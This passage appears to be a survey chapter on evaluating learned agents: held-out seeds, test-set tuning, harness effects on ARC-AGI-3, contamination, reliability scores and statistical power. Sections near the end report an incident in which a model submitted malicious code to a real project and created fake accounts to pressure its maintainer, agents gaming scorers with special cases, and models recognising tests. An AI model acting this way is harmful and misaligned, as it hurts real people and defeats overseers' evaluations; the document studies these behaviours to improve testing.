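A test on new levels needs separate training, tuning and test pools of level seeds. The developer bases every choice on tuning-pool scores and runs the agent on the test pool only once, after the last choice. If the result disappoints and the developer then changes something, the test pool has become part of the tuning pool, and the next final run needs fresh seeds. A simulator can usually generate them with almost no effort.

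Keeping the pools apart takes little effort. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to every seed used in tuning. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of agent teams, trains on seeds from 301 upward, uses a block starting at 100 for validation curves, and computes every reported number on seeds 201 to 300, with the same worlds for all methods. *RLiD* (2026) goes further and seals a set of 1,024 boards of the puzzle game Sokoban, on which the researchers run only final checkpoints. It also stores a hash of the seed list, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the list.

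The rule for choosing a checkpoint should be the same for every method. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses separate validation tasks to select each method's best checkpoint and keeps the benchmark for the final scores. A baseline that gets worse late in training can therefore still be represented by an earlier checkpoint.

On a real robot, every tuning trial takes staff time. *RACE* (2026) proposes ranking checkpoints by how well they predict the actions in held-out recordings of successful runs, without moving the robot. Averaging the prediction error, the usual method, is a poor way to rank them because it penalises every deviation from the recording, even those the policy could recover from.

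Methods should get equal tuning budgets even when the test pool is clean. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one gets 200 tuning trials and the other gets 20. If the researcher reports the tuning scores, the first method leads by 2.6 points from luck alone, as the table above shows. A separate test pool removes that lead, but not the real benefit of having searched ten times as long. The budgets should also not be too small. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), agreement with the full-budget ranking of algorithms rose quickly during the first 10 to 25 trials, and the best scores continued to improve after that. But a search may find many strong settings long before the comparison between algorithms is stable, so a small budget can produce the wrong ranking even when every method gets the same number of trials.

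### How few-seed tuning changes the ranking

Choosing hyperparameters from only a few runs can also lead to ranking algorithms incorrectly. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small control tasks and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with far fewer runs, and counted how often the ranking was wrong.

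| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each algorithm had 48 or 72 candidate settings, each run three times, so a mediocre setting could easily look like the best by chance.

Their proposed benchmark has four steps. The researcher runs every setting a few times on every task, puts the scores on a common scale, picks the setting with the best average across all tasks, and then runs that setting many more times. With three runs per combination to choose the setting and 250 runs to evaluate it, the overall order was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. Part of the gain comes from the overall order being easier to establish than the order on individual tasks, which was still less reliable. Using one setting for every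 task can also lead to poor results on some of them. One variant of DQN did worse than random play on two tasks.

This benchmark uses separate runs for choosing settings and reporting results, but both use the same six tasks, so it doesn't measure performance on new environments. Patterson and colleagues came closer to measuring this by tuning on two randomly chosen tasks and testing on all six. The ranking of the algorithms then varied widely, even with 100 runs per setting, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to tune on a few environments and use the same settings on the rest.

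### How much damage test tuning does

Outside reinforcement learning, tuning on the test set often inflates accuracy only slightly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers, using eight models on each of five benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they ran 30 repetitions. In each repetition they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and compared the best setting on validation data with the best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a standard image set, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small text benchmark. For 35 of the 40 pairs of model and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary spread between repetitions.

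Tuning every model on the test changed the rank of only 2 of the 40 models. When one model was tuned on the test and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. This supports Eimer and colleagues' warning about unequal treatment. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports a consistent finding in reinforcement learning for language models. Reporting each run's best checkpoint, instead of one at a fixed point in training, added 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new method, so the gap between them hardly changed.

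There are good reasons to check the reassuring part before applying it to learned agents. Random search ignores earlier results, while a developer who watches the test score and adjusts can fit the test more closely. Agents also vary more between training runs, and their tests are often smaller. Even when the inflation is smaller than the run-to-run noise, it is still a bias, so averaging over more runs will not remove it.

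Tuning can make performance worse even when it never uses the test data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 10% of cases, the setting that scored best on validation data did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

### Choosing a model for a shifted test

When the test is shifted, the developer has to decide whether to include the shifted conditions in the tuning pool. Including them means the agent has been tuned for those conditions before the test. But a pool of only ordinary levels may give no information about the shift. In CoinRun, an agent that fetches the coin and one that runs to the right would tie on every ordinary tuning level, so the developer would pick between them by chance.

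The argument developed in image classification, where researchers train on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and test on another, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that researchers often did not report how they chose their hyperparameters. They compared nine training methods under three selection rules, training 45,900 networks in total. The first rule scores models on held-back examples from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and scores the model on the omitted domain. The third, called the oracle, uses examples from the test domain itself. They limited the oracle to 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm and did not use it to decide when to stop training.

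The table shows accuracy for plain training and for IRM, a method for finding features whose link to the label stays the same across domains. Colored MNIST is a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains.

| Selection rule | Plain training, average of seven datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
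| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats plain training by 11.7 points when settings are chosen on the test domain (the oracle method), but loses by 0.2 points when they are chosen on the training domains. Researchers who used the oracle without mentioning it would have credited IRM with robustness that depended on seeing the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm for unseen domains is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. They accept oracle results for unfinished ideas, as long as researchers label them as oracle results and limit access to the test domain.

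Choosing a model on ordinary data keeps the test unseen and often works reasonably well. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared ordinary data with a small shifted tuning set made from one held-out combination of attributes. Ordinary data usually picked the better model, which suggests that a narrow shifted set can mislead more than it helps. Even so, the accuracy of the models picked on ordinary data was on average 9.26% short of the oracle's choice.

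Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, help explain when this works. A shift can lower every model's score without changing which model is best, in which case ordinary validation data are still a good basis for choosing. They trained 48 candidate models per task on biological data and measured the correlation between the models' rankings on validation data and after the shift. It was 0.44 to 0.77 for properties of molecules, but 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks. On the second protein task, the best network after the shift was four times as wide as the one selected on validation data. Ranking the networks by internal properties did not reliably solve the problem.

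The argument for choosing models and settings on shifted data is that those chosen on ordinary data may not perform best under shift. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that in five of six searches, the setting chosen on ordinary images was not the best on at least one shifted test set, although the loss was small. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), the measured benefit of larger models differed more between ordinary and shifted data as the training set grew, and the difference affected model selection from about a million examples. All of this evidence comes from classifiers and other predictors, and agents that act over many steps may behave differently.

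A compromise is to tune on one shift and test on another. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves a separate environment for choosing models, which in some experiments lies between the training and test conditions. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that a model that handles one unfamiliar distribution will handle another. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains at once, because settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit them all.

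For the robot that trains with joint friction from 0.5 to 1.1, a developer could choose the checkpoint at 1.2 and test at 1.4. The agent still has to extrapolate, because 1.4 is 0.3 above the training range, but the test is only 0.2 above the range used in development. The report should give both ranges. Choosing the checkpoint at 1.4 makes sense if the robot will work at that friction. The developer can then test the checkpoint on fresh instances at 1.4, but can't present the result as evidence about conditions nobody planned for.

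### Repeated submissions to a fixed test

Hiding the test seeds prevents training on them, but a developer who can submit many times still learns from the scores. In the Obstacle Tower Challenge, a 2019 competition run by the software company Unity, agents climbed a tower of generated floors. The organisers scored every submission on the same five seeds, all outside the range available for training. After more than 20 evaluations, one participant noticed that the fifth tower always gave the highest result. A typical submission reached floors 5, 5, 6, 6 and 10, so the fifth tower raised its average from 5.5 to 6.4.

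A participant in that position can keep whatever changes help on those five towers, even if they have no effect on others. Scores also vary by chance, because many agents choose actions partly at random and the physics engine was not perfectly repeatable. If an unchanged agent's scores have a standard deviation of half a floor, the best score from 20 submissions will be about 0.9 floors too high on average.

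Organisers can use more seeds, limit the number of submissions, or decide the winner with one run on a new set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another option, adding a little random noise to each score before showing it, so that small differences reveal less about the test.

BiGym 2.0 uses software to keep evaluation seeds out of development. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, write robot control programs using 60 development seeds. The server blocks requests for the evaluation seeds, and each finished program gets one scored run on 100 of them. Each model worked in three separate sessions per task, and all three count toward the result. On closing the dishwasher, the programs by Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 0%, 0% and 100% of episodes. Picking the best session after seeing the scores would have raised the result from an average of 33% to 100%.

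## Agents built on pretrained models, whose training data are unknown

Keeping test tasks out of tuning protects a test only if those tasks were not already in the agent's training data. The tester usually cannot check this for an agent built on a large pretrained model. Developers rarely disclose the vast collection of text, code and images that such a model learns from, and they often train it further on tasks they wrote, bought or generated. The model becomes an agent when someone connects it to an environment, such as a web browser, a command line or a game, through software called a harness.

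### Why nobody can design the shift

A test at friction 1.2 is out-of-distribution for a robot trained at frictions between 0.5 and 1.1, and anyone who knows the training range can confirm this. When the training data are undisclosed, testers have no range to compare against. They can sometimes show that a task is familiar, for instance by getting the model to reproduce it, but showing that a task is unfamiliar is much harder. Even with full access to the data, a search for exact copies would miss translations, close imitations, and forum threads that discuss the answer.

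*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example of such familiarity. In the first two versions of the foundation's ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The foundation sends the grids to models as numbers. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This matches the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The foundation concluded that ARC-AGI data were well represented in the model's training. This doesn't prove that the model had seen the private test puzzles, because the public ones use the same colours.

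A developer can prepare a model for private puzzles without ever seeing them. The foundation describes a loop in which a model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of generated puzzles, every private puzzle may closely resemble one in the training data. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it. The private puzzles then resemble held-out seeds, since each is a new puzzle of a familiar kind.

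### Four substitutes for a known training set

Testers can still control for particular kinds of familiarity.

| Substitute | What it controls for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written after the training cutoff (the date when the model's data end) | Memorised tasks and answers | New tasks may closely resemble old ones; an agent with web access can look up the answer; the next model may train on them |
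| Private tasks | Training on the tasks themselves | Tasks can leak when testers send them to a company's servers; training on imitations still helps; outsiders can't check them for errors |
| Freshly generated variants of public tasks | Memorised answers and wording | The method of solution stays the same; a rewrite can change the difficulty or break the task |
| The same agent on public and fresh versions | The agent's general ability | The drop mixes familiarity with any difference in difficulty; there may be no drop if both versions are familiar |

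A task's recent release date is weak protection against prior exposure when the task belongs to a well-known type. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so writing about the original may have taught the model much of what it needed.

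Rewritten tasks need a careful audit. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, and wrote four variants of each by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of an image. They then audited the 251 groups of questions that had passed a check with human solvers, and threw out 115 for problems such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. Without such an audit, some of the drop in scores on rewritten tasks would come from broken questions.

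In a paired comparison, the tester has to separate familiarity from difficulty. Suppose an agent fixes 60% of the software bugs in a public collection and 40% of freshly collected ones. The agent may remember some of the published fixes for the public bugs, but the fresh bugs may also be harder. To estimate the effect of difficulty, the tester can run an older model whose training ended before either collection appeared. If that model fixes 35% of the public bugs and 27% of the fresh ones, its 8-point drop is due to difficulty. If difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, familiarity accounts for about 12 points of the first agent's 20-point drop. That assumption is doubtful when one model is much stronger than the other.

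In *Humanity's First Exam*, the original questions were as new and unpublished as the variants, so memorisation should not favour either. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered a question correctly on all four attempts. Among the twelve best models, this rate differed between originals and variants by at most 4.5 points. Careful rewriting by itself therefore had little effect on these models' results, which gives more reason to suspect memorisation when scores drop sharply from public to rewritten questions.

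### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of ARC-AGI replaces the puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover what its actions do and how to win. To limit the value of earlier experience, the designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games. They also considered two of their games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

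There are 25 public games, which show the format, and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through the companies' own servers, and accepts a small risk that these games will leak. It reserves the other 55 for a competition. The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics, because in earlier versions training on imitations of the public puzzles also prepared a model for the private ones.

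Before including a game, the foundation had ten members of the public try it, and at least two of them had to finish every level. It also ran a program that pressed random buttons for a million steps, and rejected any game in which the program beat a level after the tutorial.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a strong human player finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent earns about (h/a)² of the credit for that level, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human earns about 1% of the level's credit. A total below 1% can therefore include levels the agent finished, so it isn't a success rate.

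When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the highest-scoring frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. Eight months later the foundation, which publishes its results as ARC Prize, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved that score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

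Even a score of 100% on the private games doesn't show that they were out-of-distribution for the model. The foundation can keep these games from a company and make them unlike the public ones, but it can't inspect the training data for similar games that the company made itself. It calls training on such games "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it as far as possible. The score does show that the agent can work out the private games, which no frontier model could do in March.

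On ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, a drop of about two-fifths. This drop can't be used to measure contamination, because the private games are harder by design. Human scores on both sets, calculated in the same way, would help separate the effects of contamination and difficulty. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set, and a matching figure for the private set would show how much harder those games are for people.

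In the other experiment, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without one. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that performance on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But neither example is among the three games it names as targets, so the two results mainly show how unevenly a harness can help. Comparing the average score on the three targeted games with the average on the rest would provide better evidence.

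### Whether the setup counts as part of the agent

The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores comes from the software around the model, since the weights are the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detailed figures for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra. On the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which summarizes a long history. The table gives scores on the semi-private games by reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

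| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly affects the score with the adapter but changes it by up to 45 points on the standard harness, perhaps because the model there has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes. The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best of the six results in each column, and these two results come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points.

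The argument for counting the setup as part of the agent is that memory is part of a policy. If a drone works out gravity from its last few readings, erasing its memory after every step would make the test unfair. OpenAI found that the official harness did roughly this to GPT-5.6 Sol. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the higher score is a better guide to what a customer would get.

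The argument against custom harnesses is that they make it harder to compare models and to credit them for their scores. ARC Prize wants to compare models through one minimal interface, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize says it excludes provider-specific settings from official scores for fairness. A harness can also contain a person's solution to the test. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, with no intelligence in the agent.

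Comparisons between scores from different setups mean very little. Anthropic's Opus 5 officially scored 30.16%, below the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained, but OpenAI's figure comes from a different harness and from the easier public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a similar mismatch in the publicity for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

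Whether a test with a harness is fair depends largely on what the harness adds. Storing the agent's own reasoning adds memory, which the agent would also have in use, while a list of strategies for these games adds the designer's knowledge of the test. A fair test can include the first kind of harness if the tester fixes it before the final run and lets every rival use its own equivalent. The score then measures the model and its harness together. ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores with and without a harness, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

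### One try and every try

An agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt, or fail a slightly different version. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure both. It contains 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. One question, for example, asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. The models answered single questions without tools, so the test measures the models that agents rely on, not complete agents.

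The usual score is the share of single tries that succeed. The stricter score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. In the terms used for other learned agents, a retry changes the sampling seed and a variant of the question changes the environment instance.

Suppose a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in one family. Its one-try score is 96%. The question with the mistake has six answers, and only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of them avoid the mistake, so the model's strict score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

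| Model | One try | All four tries at a question | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models, the best of the 18, score 96% to 98% on one try and average 86% on the strict measure. Some drop is inevitable because the strict measure requires all 16 answers to be right. If a model had a 97% chance on every answer and its errors were independent, it would get a whole family right only 61% of the time. The real models do better because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely drops when it has to answer the same question correctly four times, so most of its remaining failures depend on which variant it gets. Repeating one version of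 a task many times would make such a model look almost perfectly reliable.

Kelly and colleagues also report that nearly every model gets at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family, and they conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. That standard is generous, because a model could meet it by solving one variant and none of the other three. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed answers, and the other three variants together accounted for 11.

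In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of the question, such as the original version of a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Reliance on memorised material would produce errors like these. Visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most failures had little to do with memorisation.

### Questions that some model had already failed

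The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models gave a wrong answer in four tries. Variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models handle everyday questions consistently, and Kelly and colleagues say so. The figure would presumably be higher on unfiltered easy questions.

Such a filter also keeps questions that a model failed by bad luck. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of error, 64% of questions would produce at least one error and pass the filter, even if all were equally hard. The models used for filtering would then tend to improve on a retest without having changed. This matters less for the published scores, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. Those models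 can still share weaknesses with the ones used for filtering.

For people, the researchers selected in the opposite direction, keeping an original question only if at least three of the four people who attempted it solved it. Human accuracy was 80.3% on all the candidates and 90.8% on the questions that remained. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, like the score of a checkpoint chosen on the test set, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions and to measure accuracy. People answered each original question once and never saw the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

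### An unchanged scorer

Testers usually change the environment but keep the same scorer (the program, person or model that decides whether the agent succeeded). An agent that has learned to satisfy the scorer can then pass every shifted test. For example, a coding agent that has learned to pass automated checks by writing special cases for them can do the same in a new project or programming language, as long as the same kind of check decides the result.

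As with the coin in CoinRun, a good score can't show which goal the agent learned, in this case satisfying the scorer or doing what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. Telling a model only what its grader rewards isn't enough. If a model is told that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops) and starts to use them, it may have inferred that the user likes them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train the model further on made-up documents that present as fact that the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers want another.

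One study applied its method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. This suggests that the risk grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train agents. However, the evidence comes from a single run, and training on invented documents may have side effects of its own.

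A tester can hold out the scorer as well as the tasks. The held-out scorer should judge the same goal by different means, such as hidden checks or expert review, and nobody should use it in training or tuning. Suppose a coding agent passes 90% of familiar tasks and 88% of shifted ones under the usual scorer, but 62% and 60% under the held-out one. The shift lowers the pass rate by 2 points under both scorers, while switching to the held-out scorer lowers it by 28 points on both sets of tasks. Before attributing that 28-point gap to the agent, the tester should run known good solutions through both scorers, because the held-out one may just be stricter or wrong.

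The held-out scorer has to examine passes as well as failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 re-examine those marked wrong. It flagged 3% of them as possibly right, which suggests that few correct answers were failed. But checking only the failures can't reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted.

### Agents that recognise a test

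An agent may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They examined whether the models could tell such tests from real use and whether they tended to do so. These can differ, because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one. Searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests therefore gives at best a lower limit on how often it recognises them.

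An agent can behave worse when it suspects a test, although the usual worry is that it will behave better. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows this. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

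A tester who dismissed such attacks because the model had described its situation as a simulation would have missed behaviour that had already occurred against a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but wrote more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate may reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

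A tester can also give a model the false belief that it is in a simulation. Anthropic found four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A tester who wants to know how an agent acts in use should remove such statements, make the tools and data resemble real ones, and keep the agent technically unable to reach anyone outside. Running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test shows how much those signs affect its behaviour, though the comparison can miss a model that recognises both versions as tests. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method, which changes a model's beliefs through training instead of through cues in the test, could help here too.

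## How many training runs and test environments are needed

Even a fair test on unseen instances can give a misleading result by chance. The size of this error depends on how many agents the researcher trained and how many environment instances the test includes, and more of one does not make up for too few of the other.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a researcher trains R agents with the same method and runs each for one episode on the same L instances. The average score then varies with the sources described earlier: the training run, the instance, and a residual that combines luck within an episode with how well particular agents suit particular instances. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the one that unlimited runs and instances would give:

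SE = √(run variance / R + instance variance / L + residual variance / (R × L)).

Each variance is the square of a standard deviation. Take standard deviations of 8 points between runs, 30 between instances and 40 for the residual. Five runs on 200 instances then give

√(64/5 + 900/200 + 1,600/1,000) = √(12.8 + 4.5 + 1.6) = 4.3 points.

| Design | Episodes | Run term | Instance term | Residual term | Standard error |
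|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 200 instances | 1,000 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 runs, 2,000 instances | 10,000 | 12.8 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| 20 runs, 200 instances | 4,000 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| One fixed agent, 200 instances | 200 | none | 4.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Testing on 2,000 instances instead of 200 lowers the error only from 4.3 to 3.7 points. With five runs, the error cannot fall below √12.8, or 3.6 points, so thousands of episodes do not make up for too few runs when the claim is about a method. Training 15 more agents instead lowers the error to 2.8 points and uses fewer than half as many episodes as the 2,000-instance test.

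The last row is for someone who wants to know how well one particular agent works. The run term drops out because the claim doesn't cover other agents. Adding instances keeps reducing the error, which would fall to 1.1 points with 2,000 instances.

### Episodes are not independent samples

A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 episodes in the first row as 1,000 independent measurements. The standard deviation of a single episode is √(64 + 900 + 1,600) = 50.6 points, and dividing it by √1,000 gives a standard error of 1.6 instead of the correct 4.3. A nominal 95% confidence interval based on 1.6 would contain the true average only about 53% of the time. With 10,000 episodes from the same five runs, the incorrect standard error falls to 0.5 and the coverage to about 21%.

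*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, avoids this mistake by treating the training seed as the unit of replication. It notes that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds. A paper may have made this mistake if it reports a tiny margin of error even though its individual runs have very different averages.

Researchers often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the run averages by √R. In the example, this gives about 3.8 points. That is correct for a claim about these 200 instances, but the standard error for a claim about new instances must also include the instance term.

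The instance term can be larger, as it was for the memory-free agents in Reveron-Fonseca's grid world. By his variance estimates, 30 runs on 64 maps give a 95% interval of about ±3 points for those maps, but about ±8 points for new ones. Narrowing the interval for new maps to ±5 points would take about 140 maps, even with unlimited runs.

A rule such as "use ten seeds" can't suit every experiment. Reveron-Fonseca recommends that researchers first run a short pilot, testing each saved agent several times to estimate the variances, and then use those estimates to choose the numbers of runs and maps.

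### One intersection or 164

Many benchmarks use a single instance to represent a whole task. With the standard deviations above, the instance term alone would then be 30 points, no matter how many agents the researcher trained. The error can be even larger if someone chose the instance for convenience, since convenient instances tend to be easy.

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in traffic-light control. They tested six control methods from an existing benchmark on 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City. Four of the methods use reinforcement learning. The score is the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under a simple untuned timer, so a score below 1 beats the timer. They weighted each intersection by how often its type occurs.

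On the single intersection used for the reported results, the learning method IPPO scored 0.84. Over the whole family it scored 1.7, the worst of the six methods, and a tuned timer and a rule-based controller beat all four learning methods. More runs at the original intersection could not have revealed this, because the ranking there was different.

In standard control tasks, too, methods that tied in one environment differed in others. Four learning methods got perfect scores on the usual version of cartpole, but their scores differed across 576 versions with different physical settings. In a quadcopter task, two methods did equally well on one obstacle course, but their scores on another differed by about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

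Jayawardana and colleagues trained a new agent for each instance, so these results concern training methods and don't show how a frozen agent would perform at an unfamiliar intersection. The researchers also caution against treating the results as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic lights.

Training on every intersection in a family takes a lot of compute, but the overall score can be estimated from a subset. In one study, grouping similar intersections and testing one from each group worked better than picking intersections at random, but a reasonably accurate estimate still required about half of the family.

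### Comparing two methods on the same tests

A researcher comparing two methods should use the same test seeds for both. A hard instance then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. With 20 runs per method and 200 instances, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points if each method gets its own instances. If the methods share instances, and each instance is equally hard for both, the standard error is 2.7 points.

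A test environment is rarely equally hard for both methods being compared. Reveron-Fonseca compared agents with and without memory on the same 64 maps, using the same training seeds for both. He would need 21 training seeds to estimate the gap to within ±5 points on those maps. To estimate it as precisely for maps in general, he would need 178 seeds with the same 64 maps, because the gap varies from map to map. Testing on more maps would improve that estimate far more efficiently.

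Researchers can pair training runs too. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, much as Driver Dojo separates maps from traffic. Two agents trained under the same seed can then face the same starting states even if their networks differ in size, so some of the random variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

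A permutation test can check whether the paired differences are larger than chance would explain. If two methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher applies every combination of plus and minus signs to the differences and counts how often their total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Five pairs have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so even if one method wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. If it wins ten out of ten, the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A paired t-test can give a lower p-value with five runs, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed.

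For unpaired runs, the number needed per method to detect a true difference Δ is approximately

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / Δ)².

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation across runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

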